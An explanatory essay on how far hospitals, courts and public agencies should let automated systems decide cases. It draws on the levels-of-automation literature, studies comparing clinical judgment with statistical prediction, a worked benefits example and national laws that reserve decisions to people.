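# Where to stop automating decisions in health, justice and public services once the machine is good enough

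## What an institution decides when it stops automating, and what "good enough" is measured against

Hospitals, courts and public agencies use computer systems to help decide whether a brain scan shows bleeding, a driver owes a fine or a family gets a benefit. Some systems only inform a member of staff, who then decides, while others act on their own. Many are now adequate but still make errors, so each institution has to choose how much of a decision to hand over.

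An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that takes effect without anyone considering the case. *Decision support* is a system that gives a score, a recommendation or a draft to a person who then decides. The *stopping point* is the point in a decision process beyond which an institution does not let the machine act alone. An institution can have a stopping point that nobody chose or wrote down. For example, if an office's software can pay a claim on its own but can only send a doubtful one to a caseworker, the stopping point is just before refusal.

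### From advice to full automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for this long before the current AI systems. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people work the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles from a distance, and how the operator's job changes as the computer takes on more of it. They set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, carried the scale over to automation in general. In paraphrase, with a benefits office as the example, it runs like this:

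| Level | What the computer does | In a benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | A caseworker reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | The screen lists every possible outcome |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists the two or three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows "refuse"; the caseworker decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | One click sends the refusal letter |
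| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time | The letter goes at midnight unless someone stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The letter goes; the caseworker gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | The caseworker can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person if it sees reason to | The caseworker hears of some cases |
| 10 | Acts without reference to anyone | No caseworker |

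For a claimant, the biggest change is from level 5 to level 6, because a caseworker's illness or overload causes a backlog at level 5 but refusals at level 6. Levels 2 to 5 are decision support, and levels 7 and above are automated decision-making. Level 6 is automated in any case that nobody opens before midnight. An *override*, a person's decision to depart from the system's recommendation, is ordinary work at level 4, but at level 6 it depends on somebody noticing in time.

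Parasuraman and colleagues also split the job into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it) and pointed out that each can be automated to a different level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician then interprets the images and decides on treatment, so the analysis is highly automated but the choice hardly is. If the hospital lets the score reorder the queue of scans, however, it has automated a decision about who waits, though nobody there would describe it as handing over a diagnosis.

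Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They would therefore have a designer ask first how people perform at a proposed level of automation (their workload, grasp of the situation, alertness and skill over time), and only then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors are.

The ladder describes a single case. An institution with thousands of cases can put them on different rungs through *selective automation*, in which the machine decides some cases, usually those where its confidence is highest, and the rest go to people. A benefits office might pay the clearest claims automatically and send the others to staff. This works only if the system is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the claims it marks as 90% certain should turn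 out as it predicted.

A further step is full automation with later audit. In justice, for example, a traffic authority can send fines straight from camera readings and have somebody check a sample each month. This is still human oversight, but of a different kind. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds: real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient; systemic oversight, where developers monitor aggregate results and retrain the system; and compliance oversight, where an officer enforces legal or contractual duties. Auditing a sample of fines can improve next month's fines, but it doesn't help a driver who has already paid a wrong one unless the authority reopens the case.

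### Who sets the stopping point

A legislature can set the stopping point by statute. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems, and some laws depend on whether there was *meaningful human involvement*, which means that a person truly decided because they understood the case and had the power and time to change the result. A regulator can set the stopping point through the terms of an approval, for example by clearing a scan-reading tool to assist a radiologist but not to replace one. An agency head can set it by internal order.

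Lower in the institution, people set the stopping point less formally. The official who buys the software picks the score above which the system flags a case, or the vendor does if the official has no view. Front-line staff can also move the stopping point. A caseworker with four minutes per file who accepts every recommendation has moved the office from level 4 to close to level 7, and no document records the change. Gaube and colleagues warn about a formal version of this problem, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Such an office still has a human decision-maker on paper, so no one can tell from a statute or an order where automation stops in practice without checking what the staff do.

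### Good enough compared with what

Here, *good enough* means meeting a stated standard that allows some error. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for setting a threshold and taking the first option that meets it. Someone has to set the threshold, though it may rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

Institutions can judge a system that makes decisions about people against four main benchmarks. One is the average practitioner, such as the typical radiologist, judge or caseworker. This benchmark is appealing because the patient or claimant would otherwise have met such a person. But few institutions have measured how well their average practitioner performs, and an average hides how errors are distributed. A single system repeats the same mistake in every office that uses it, while caseworkers' mistakes vary from person to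 person.

Another possible standard is the best expert. This suits decisions that nobody can undo, and because software costs little to copy, an institution may see no reason to settle for average performance. But the best expert sees very few people. If a hospital rejects a tool because it performs worse than the leading specialist, even though it performs better than the doctors on duty at night, patients who arrive at night will still be treated by those doctors.

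A third standard is current practice as a whole, including its delays and the people it never reaches. A claimant who waits eight months for a correct answer has gone eight months without the money, and comparing only error rates leaves out that harm. This standard is usually the most favourable to the machine, but it is also the easiest to manipulate, because an agency that cuts staff and lets the queue grow lowers the standard its software must meet.

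Finally, an institution can set a maximum error rate, such as one wrongful refusal per hundred eligible claims. This limit does not loosen when staffing declines, but the institution has to measure how many errors occur. If staff cannot meet the limit either, the institution may reject the machine for failing a standard it never applied to them.

### "We want good enough"

Officials seldom state their standard aloud, but one at the US Department of Transportation came close. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini, a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text and writes text on request). According to notes of a meeting that month, the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're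 flooding the zone." He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce the draft.

More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One attendee recalled the presenter's estimate that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, with staff doing the rest. The presenter used a topic from the audience to produce something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but it seemed to lack the legally important part, the text for the Code of Federal Regulations. One employee thought the job would become proofreading. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to handing rulemaking to a high school intern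 and said that people would get hurt.

A rule governs many people at once rather than deciding one person's case. Officials would still review and issue it, so the plan was for decision support. The question of standards is the same, though, and Zerzan's answer is less open than it sounds, because he named two things the rule need not be without saying what it must be. Of the four standards, his remarks best fit present practice, including its delays. Complex rules can take months or years, so 30 days would be a real gain if the rules held up. But the department had also had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 attorneys, so it had fewer people to find Gemini's mistakes.

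Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that the department's leaders seemed to accept the legal and policy risks in exchange for speed and volume. His later essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), is more useful on what a standard might contain. Ascher would match the amount of review to the seriousness of a possible mistake, and would have an agency generate only as much text as its staff can check. He would also rule out tasks where checking takes as much effort as doing the work. It is harder, for example, for a lawyer to verify that a draft rule fits all relevant precedent than that it fits the holding of one named case. He therefore thinks any plan to automate the vast majority of a rulemaking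 task deserves extreme scepticism, though he accepts that the models can do a good deal of substantive work under supervision.

Only part of what has happened to the plan since then is visible. Even before the demonstration, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) acknowledged a gap in the core technical capabilities the department needed to use AI at scale. By summer 2026, the worry had shifted to how rules made with AI would fare in court. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Federal law requires reasoned decision-making in rulemaking, and former officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), SEJ's summary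 of a Bloomberg report. The summary describes the department using AI agents to sort public comments on proposed rules and detect their sentiment, which is a narrower use than drafting.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has also written a general AI policy, Order 1351.41. The published copy is dated 26 August 2026 but still gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026". Under the order, a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate AI results that go into a final action document. This sets a written stopping point for automation, but the order doesn't specify how long the employee gets or what standard the draft must meet. The department will destroy prompts and outputs after seven days, except for material that staff must move into official records, whereas Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts. The order's policy sections do not mention using AI to draft rules,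 and it remains unclear whether the department has issued a rule that Gemini drafted or has dropped the idea.

### A million claims

Suppose an agency does state a number. It receives 1,000,000 claims, 5% of them ineligible, and its system correctly classifies 97% of the eligible claims and 97% of the ineligible ones.

| | System refuses | System pays | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible | 28,500 | 921,500 | 950,000 |
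| Ineligible | 48,500 | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Total | 77,000 | 923,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system refuses 77,000 people, and 28,500 of them, or 37%, were entitled to the money. Nothing has malfunctioned. Eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them yields a lot of people. If *p* is the ineligible share and *a* the accuracy on both groups, the wrongful share of refusals is

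$$\frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{(1-p)(1-a)+pa}$$

With *a* still at 97%, that comes to 11% if 20% of claims are ineligible and 75% if 1% are, so the same software with the same accuracy can be tolerable in one programme and dreadful in another.

The figure of 97% has a further defect, which is that it counts both kinds of error alike. Take a second system, right on 99% of eligible claims and 59% of ineligible ones. It also makes 30,000 errors and also scores 97% overall. But it wrongly refuses 9,500 people instead of 28,500, and wrongly pays 20,500 instead of 1,500. Choosing between the two means deciding how many wrongful payments one wrongful refusal is worth, and no accuracy figure contains that exchange rate. (An office that simply paid everybody would score 95%.)

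The first system wrongly refuses 28,500 people, or three in every hundred eligible claims, and whether that is good enough depends on which of the four standards the institution uses. If the average caseworker is right on 95% of each group, caseworkers would wrongly refuse 47,500 people, so the machine passes. It fails against an expert who is right on 99% and would wrongly refuse 9,500. It also fails a ceiling of one wrongful refusal per hundred eligible claims. Against present practice, the result depends on how many claims caseworkers decide. If the same caseworkers reach only 600,000 of the claims in a year, they wrongly refuse as many people as the machine does and leave another 380,000 entitled people without an answer.

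An agency can change the result by moving the stopping point, without changing the software. If it lets the system pay but not refuse, staff receive 77,000 files instead of a million, and the system turns nobody away on its own. The outcome for the 28,500 then depends on whether caseworkers find them among files the system has already marked for refusal.

### Where the positions part

One position is to automate wherever the machine decides better than people do, because each case kept from it then adds avoidable errors. Another is to leave the decision, or at least the last word, to a person, even at some cost in accuracy. A third divides the cases between machine and person. The fourth is *staged release*, in which an institution reduces human review step by step as the system builds up a record. Their holders disagree about values, including that exchange rate between errors, but much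 of the dispute is over five questions of fact:

- Do a person and a machine together decide better than either alone? If they do worse than the machine, keeping a person in every case costs accuracy and needs some other justification.
- Do reviewers still catch the errors of a system that is usually right? *Automation bias* is following a system's output in place of other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Automation complacency* is ceasing to check because the system is usually right.
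- Does accuracy last? *Drift* is a fall in accuracy because the people, records or practices that a system meets have changed. A *feedback loop* arises when a system's decisions alter the data by which the institution later judges or retrains it; an office that refuses a valid claim may never learn that the claim was valid.
- Can an institution take a decision back after automating it? *Deskilling*, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided because a machine now does it, could leave nobody to take over.
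- Who bears the errors that remain, and can they contest them? The 28,500 might be spread evenly among claimants, or they might mostly be people with irregular earnings and no help with an appeal.

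## The case for automating wherever the machine decides better than people

If software would refuse 28,500 eligible claimants and caseworkers would refuse 47,500, keeping the caseworkers denies another 19,000 people money they are entitled to. On this view, the machine only has to be better than whoever would otherwise decide. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument" and think it far too optimistic, but the evidence for it goes back almost a century.

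### Psychiatrists against a tally

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 factors were favourable, including his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the results for two of them. They were right about 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, against 86% for the tally. They were right about 30% and 51% of the men they expected to fail, against 51% for the tally. So the tally did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each count. It also gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists left many undecided, as Grove and Meehl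 (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out. (They put the sample at 3,000 men, a thousand from each of three prisons. The figure of 1,000 that often appears is a slip.)

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies comparing two ways of combining facts about a person into a prediction. Either somebody weighs the facts in their head (clinical prediction), or a formula or table based on past cases combines them (statistical prediction). Meehl set aside how the facts were gathered and asked which method was more accurate given a fixed set of data and only a few possible outcomes. The statistical method did at least as well in every study.

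In 1941, Wittman reported on a 30-item scale for predicting how adults with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were impressions that psychiatrists routinely formed. The scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff, judging in conference, were right for 52%. For patients who didn't improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all 343 patients, that works out at about 81% against 45%. People still had to observe the patients, but adding up the item scores produced more accurate predictions than the staff's combined judgment.

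Grove and his co-authors later gathered 136 studies in which people and a mechanical rule predicted the same thing about health or behaviour. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were about level and 8 favoured the people. Those eight had nothing obvious in common. If they had clustered in one branch of medicine, for example, hospitals would have had a reason to stop automating there. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 48 predictions. According to Recht's summary, 52% favoured statistics, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinicians.

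These results are more impressive because most of the 136 studies gave the clinicians all the information the formula had and more, while none gave the formula more than the clinicians. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after reading test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, and then interviewing each student. An equation using only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

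None of these comparisons involved the large language models that hospitals and agencies can now buy. These models can read a case file as written, whereas Meehl's formulas needed a person to turn the file into numbers first. The earlier results are a good reason to expect current systems to do well on similar tasks, but an institution can learn how much better they do than people only by comparing the two on its own cases.

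### Judges who disagree with each other

A formula gives identical cases the same answer, even if it has no special insight into them. People often don't. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) distinguish bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, from noise, which scatters them. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 written cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. Executives at an insurance company guessed that two of their underwriters would price the same risk about 10% apart, but the typical gap among 48 underwriters was 55%.

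If we measure error by its square, the two sources simply add up:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

So a formula that gave each case the average judge's answer, prejudices included, would still make smaller errors than the judges do. It would drop the second term and keep the first. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, makes the legal version of the point, which is that removing noise prevents unequal treatment as well as error. (This is safe to say of a fixed formula. A language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so an agency that buys one for its consistency had better test for it.)

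I don't think noise alone gets anyone to automation, though.

Binding rules also reduce differences between people's decisions. While the federal sentencing guidelines were mandatory, harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than their colleagues', according to the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast, and the gap doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Sunstein told the same programme that he and his co-authors neither expect nor want algorithms to replace human judgment in every field.

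### The office as it is

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, extend the comparison from individuals to whole agencies. An agency is already an algorithm in their sense, a series of steps that turns a file into a result, carried out by tired people with limited memories and by committees that suppress dissent. Officials are also inscrutable and prone to bias, the faults that critics find in software. An administrator should therefore ask which of the two works better, rather than expect either to be perfect.

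Delay counts when comparing machines with people. The US tax agency estimated in early 2022 that it still had as many as 35 million returns from 2021 to process, according to Coglianese and Lai's summary of their own argument, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (The Regulatory Review, 2022). The agency planned to hire up to 10,000 people to work through them, which comes to 3,500 returns per recruit.

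Automation can also make mistakes easier to correct. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that fixing one program may be easier than retraining many officials. The fix corrects the mistake in every office that had it. An agency can also test the program on thousands of old files and count the errors before using it on live cases, which few agencies could do with their staff.

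Research by Kleinberg and colleagues indicates that using a machine-learning system for bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. The gains look larger for the strictest judges. According to *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), those judges could keep their present reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people, because they are currently strict with lower-risk defendants too. Both figures are projections. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate this for the people the system would release.

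### The price of preferring people

The evidence strongly favours machines, yet uptake has been slow. In *Robophobia*, the law professor Woods blames prejudice, citing studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the human was less effective. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the governor shut the programme down. Crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state in 2018, but the governor announced no special change of policy in response.

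Woods doesn't mind a patient choosing a worse surgeon for himself. He objects to preferences that harm other people, as when a parent picks the worse doctor for a child or one litigant's preference for human judges leaves the public with a slower and less fair court. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that a court would use an algorithm for bail unless someone made a compelling due-process case against it. Where human intervention cancels the machine's advantage, he would consider removing the human.

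Woods argues for sometimes using machines that are still worse than people, provided they will soon overtake them, but the evidence for better machines does not support going that far. Today's defendants would suffer extra errors for the benefit of later defendants, based on a forecast that may well come from the vendor. Woods warns that sellers have enormous incentives to persuade institutions to adopt their products. He also accepts that officials might reasonably reject a system that reduces harm overall but increases it for a group the courts have already treated badly.

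People may be less prejudiced against algorithms than supposed. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) uses the term *algorithm aversion* for preferring human deciders even though algorithms generally outperform them. It also notes a softer form, in which people have no clear evidence about which performs better. The softer form isn't obviously a mistake, since few institutions publish the comparison. *In Praise of Computation*, which reports preliminary findings on simple choices between a person and an algorithm in diverse settings, found people about equally divided. A significant number moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it.

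### Where this view stops

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. People make errors, and two people with the same file often disagree.
2. A slow decision does harm even when it is correct.
3. An institution can measure a machine's errors and correct them centrally.
4. Each case that the institution keeps from a more accurate machine therefore adds avoidable errors.
5. So the stopping point belongs where the machine's measured accuracy drops below people's.

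Machines and people should be compared on each kind of case, because an overall average can hide cases where the machine does worse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claimants have steady wages and 100 have irregular earnings. Caseworkers are right on 90% of both groups, while the machine is right on 98% of the steady claims but only 70% of the irregular ones. Caseworkers alone make 100 errors and the machine alone makes 48. If the machine takes the steady claims and caseworkers take the rest, the total falls to 28. Someone who wants to automate wherever the machine is better should therefore leave the irregular claims to caseworkers, even though the machine is more accurate overall.

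### The broken leg

Meehl saw a difficulty with this from the start. Suppose a statistical table gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero, while the table's estimate stays at 90% because it doesn't account for injuries. In a benefits office, the missing information might be a letter explaining that a large deposit was a loan from the claimant's sister.

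Meehl accepted that people can spot cases that a formula gets wrong, but he replied that institutions should keep score of how often they are right when they claim to have spotted one. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and staff override it in 80. If 50 of the overrides fix an error and 30 create one, the total rises to 920. If only 20 fix an error and 60 create one, it falls to 860. Overriding improves accuracy only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where staff override it, which is a demanding test when it is wrong in only one case in ten overall. Meehl wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word" on whether a clinician meets that test, however certain the clinician feels.

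The studies in which clinicians had extra information suggest that "broken legs", facts unknown to the model that justify overriding it, are uncommon, or that people see too many false ones. But an override that saves one patient's life might justify several that merely cause an unnecessary test, so any score of overrides should weight them by their consequences. An institution can also add the missing fact to the model's inputs, but only after somebody has noticed the problem.

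### Why the formula wins

Recht accepts Meehl's result and thinks it follows almost by definition from the rules of the contest. Everyone agrees in advance on the recorded data, a short list of outcomes and a penalty for wrong predictions, and then judges each contestant by the average penalty. Let *x* be a person's recorded data, $n_x$ the number of people out of *N* with that data, $q_x$ the share of them who reoffend (or recover, or default), and $p_x$ the prediction they all receive. With a penalty *S*, the average is

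$$S_{\text{avg}}=\sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p_x,1)+(1-q_x)\,S(p_x,0)\Big]$$

This expression includes nothing about an individual except the group that his data put him in. The best prediction for each group depends only on the penalty and $q_x$, the group's rate. If the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is $q_x$ itself. Nobody knows the future rate, but the past rate is a sensible guess if the future resembles the past, and a statistical formula looks up past rates. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of measure fixes the best procedure.

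The proof covers only predictors who must give the same answer for people with the same recorded data. It therefore excludes by assumption "broken leg" cases, in which a person knows something relevant that the records omit. Suppose 200 prisoners have identical records and 60 of them will reoffend. A formula that predicts 30% for everyone gets an average penalty of 0.21. A psychiatrist who predicts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half gets 0.25 if the division is arbitrary. But if he has noticed something that isn't in the records, and 10 of the first hundred and 50 of the second do reoffend, his penalty is 0.17, which is lower than the formula's.

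Meehl's side therefore has more than a tautology. In most of the 136 studies the clinicians had information the formula lacked and could have used it to beat the formula, but they seldom did. Recht's criticism is stronger when applied to how the problem was set up, because somebody first had to reduce it to a few outcomes and some boxes on a form. Meehl himself thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, and a doctor or trial judge may care about benefits to the person in front of them that no score includes. As Recht notes of medical records, language models widen the range of material a machine can read, but that doesn't settle what should count as a good result.

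### What the view needs

The decision must have a right answer that someone can measure. An auditor can usually establish whether a claimant's income was under the limit last March, but no one can measure whether a sentence is just. The 1981 study could therefore show that judges disagreed, but not which of them was wrong. Coglianese and Lai argue that agencies should automate only if they can state their goal with mathematical precision, including how much accuracy they would give up for a more even distribution of outcomes. Woods agrees that an algorithm is the wrong choice for officials who don't want to say what they are maximising.

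The measured accuracy also has to last, because a formula's advantage comes from past rates, and those rates change.

The institution must also be able to fix the code and put errors right for the people they harmed. A tax office can do this by sending a late refund with interest, but a court can't give back a month that someone wrongly spent in jail.

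## The case for leaving the decision, or the last word, to a person

Suppose a bail system stayed accurate for years and jailed fewer people than the judges did, with no rise in crime. Some people would still want a judge to decide, because they believe certain decisions belong to people however accurate the machine becomes. Others would accept the system's decision as long as a person signs it or can step in. This second view depends much more on evidence, because a signature is a safeguard only if the person signing can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

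Politicians tend to use the phrase "human in the loop" for both views, but the two lead to different laws. Laws that reserve decisions for people list the decisions no machine may make, while laws that give a person the last word set tests of what that person actually did.

### Judging one case on its merits

Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), bases the argument for leaving decisions to people on *individual justice*, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A statistical system can't do this, because it works by generalising from them. Even with more data, it would still be comparing each case with a group of others, though a narrower one.

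Suppose a rule cuts the benefit of anyone who misses an appointment without "good reason", and a claimant missed hers because she was waiting for an ambulance with a neighbour who had fallen. A system trained on old files might show that officials accepted 40% of similar excuses. That rate doesn't establish whether her reason was good, which is what the official has to decide.

The standard reply, given by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), is that all judgment generalises. An official who believes a claimant's story about helping a neighbour who fell is relying on a hunch about how often people invent such stories, and that hunch may be worse than the formula. This seems right about whether the neighbour fell. It is less convincing about whether helping a neighbour *ought* to count, since old files only record what earlier officials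 thought. An official can also consider facts that the form has no box for. The drawback is that decisions become less consistent, because the next official may not accept helping a neighbour as an excuse.

### A hearing before the loss

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) starts from two legal protections that predate computers. People usually get notice and a chance to be heard when a US agency decides their case, and the public can comment before an agency makes a general rule. Citron argued that automated systems decide cases and make rules at the same time, without either protection. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers in Colorado wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Under one of them, the system denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast cancer because of income and asset limits that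 no law authorised. Nobody had voted for those limits or commented on them, and patients had little chance of discovering them.

Citron would keep automation away from policies that call for discretion. Many of her other proposals would make automation safer without putting a person in charge of each case. For example, she wanted systems to record which rules they applied and hearing officers to explain how far they relied on the computer.

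Due process is a weaker argument for human decisions than it first appears. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), US courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, how much an extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden it would place on the government. A more accurate machine leaves fewer errors for a hearing to correct, which weakens the claim to a hearing. Anyone who still wants one needs a reason that doesn't depend on error rates.

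### Someone who can be moved by reasons

One reason to leave a decision to a person is that the people it affects are entitled to an answer from somebody who could have been persuaded. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that how we reach a result matters as well as the result itself. How much it matters plausibly varies with the decision. A patient having a scan mostly wants the reading to be correct, but a defendant facing prison may also want the sentence to come from someone who has listened and will take responsibility for it.

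Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), expected the argument that people catch machines' mistakes to weaken as the machines improved. They therefore based their case on *role-reversibility*, the principle that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who sentences a driver, for example, knows that she could one day be tried for the same offence.

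Large language models make the argument from responsiveness harder to defend. A tally of parole factors couldn't respond to an argument, but a language model can take in a plea nobody has made before, change its answer and write out reasons. It may also change its answer for a bad argument, as judges do. Role-reversibility still separates people from software, because no improvement in a model would make it a fellow citizen who could be sentenced in turn. The theory leaves open how many extra months of wrongful detention would be worth accepting to preserve role-reversibility.

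### Aziz Huq's objection

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected a general right to have a person make the decision. He observed that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely or justified it clearly, and he found that none of four possible grounds supports it: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and harm to third parties.

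A claimant who gets a bad decision from a machine needs a better one, and in real offices a human decision is only sometimes better. Many human decisions involve no hearing, just someone reading a form, while an agency can let people check and correct the data that a machine will use. The reasons an official writes down may also not be his actual reasons. Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision", using "calibrated" broadly to cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

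His critics' simplest reply is that he defeats only the case for a general right to a human decision, which few people want. Showing that nobody needs a human to issue a parking fine doesn't settle who should decide whether to take a child into care.

Another reply is that even perfect calibration leaves some individuals wrongly refused. Of 100 people whom a perfectly calibrated system refuses with 90% confidence, about ten should have had the money. A right to calibration in the ordinary sense gives those ten no grounds for complaint, so they need a way to reopen their own cases. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) accordingly focuses on contesting decisions. Such a right can let the machine decide first and require a person only when somebody objects. It meets much of the due process worry at far lower cost than having a person decide every case, though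 it doesn't satisfy anyone who thinks a criminal sentence must come from a fellow citizen.

### Rules with and without discretion

Legislatures have mostly sorted decisions by how much judgment the law leaves open. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue an administrative act fully automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a vague term applies, such as whether a candidate is "suitable".

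Even a system that predicted perfectly how officials would use their discretion would fail this test, because accuracy is not part of it. But section 35a covers only acts that a machine issues entirely on its own, so an official may sign what the same system recommends.

German law also provides for cases like Meehl's broken leg. Section 24 of the same Act requires authorities that use automatic systems to consider facts relevant to the individual case that the automatic procedure would miss. In tax, where the law allows fully automatic assessments, the return has a free-text field. If a taxpayer writes in it, the return goes to an official.

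Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, are similar but more detailed. An authority may automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. People must write the processing rules in advance, which excludes systems that learn their own rules from data. Authorities may not automate decisions on requests for review, so a person decides each one.

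France took up this question earlier than almost any other country. A data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). On 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld, with conditions, a statute that let agencies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The agency must tell the person that an algorithm decided. If the person appeals, the agency can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. It must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case, so it can't rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

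The ban on self-revising rules covers fewer systems than it seems to, because engineers usually train a model and freeze it before using it to decide cases. The duty to explain is the bigger obstacle for a neural network, because an agency can validate every update and still be unable to say in detail why the model refused a particular applicant.

### Approving but not refusing

Several US states instead limit automation according to the decision's outcome. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers' AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that determination. The law also bars AI tools from relying solely on group data, which is close to writing Binns's individual justice into statute. Texas went further in 2025 and barred the companies that review treatment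 requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Nebraska's law of the same year is looser. It prohibits only using AI as the *sole* basis for a denial, so an insurer could try to comply by having a person sign off on an algorithm's decision.

A person can sign off on a decision very quickly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months, after software had matched diagnoses to procedures.

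All of these laws let insurers automate approvals. Canada's immigration department has handled visitor visas in a similar way. Its models can determine that a routine application meets the eligibility conditions, but officers make every refusal, and the department says the models never recommend one.

One argument is for automating approvals but leaving refusals to staff. A refusal takes something from an identifiable person, who is owed reasons and may want a hearing, while someone who gets what they asked for rarely wants either. Wrongful refusals can also do more harm than wrongful approvals. An agency that wrongly pays a claim loses some money and can sometimes recover it, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose her flat during a four-month wait for an appeal. Since most applications are good, automating approvals still saves most of the work. Finland's safeguards make the same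 distinction. An automated decision is normally allowed only if the person can ask for a free review, but this isn't required when the authority grants the request and no other party has a stake in it.

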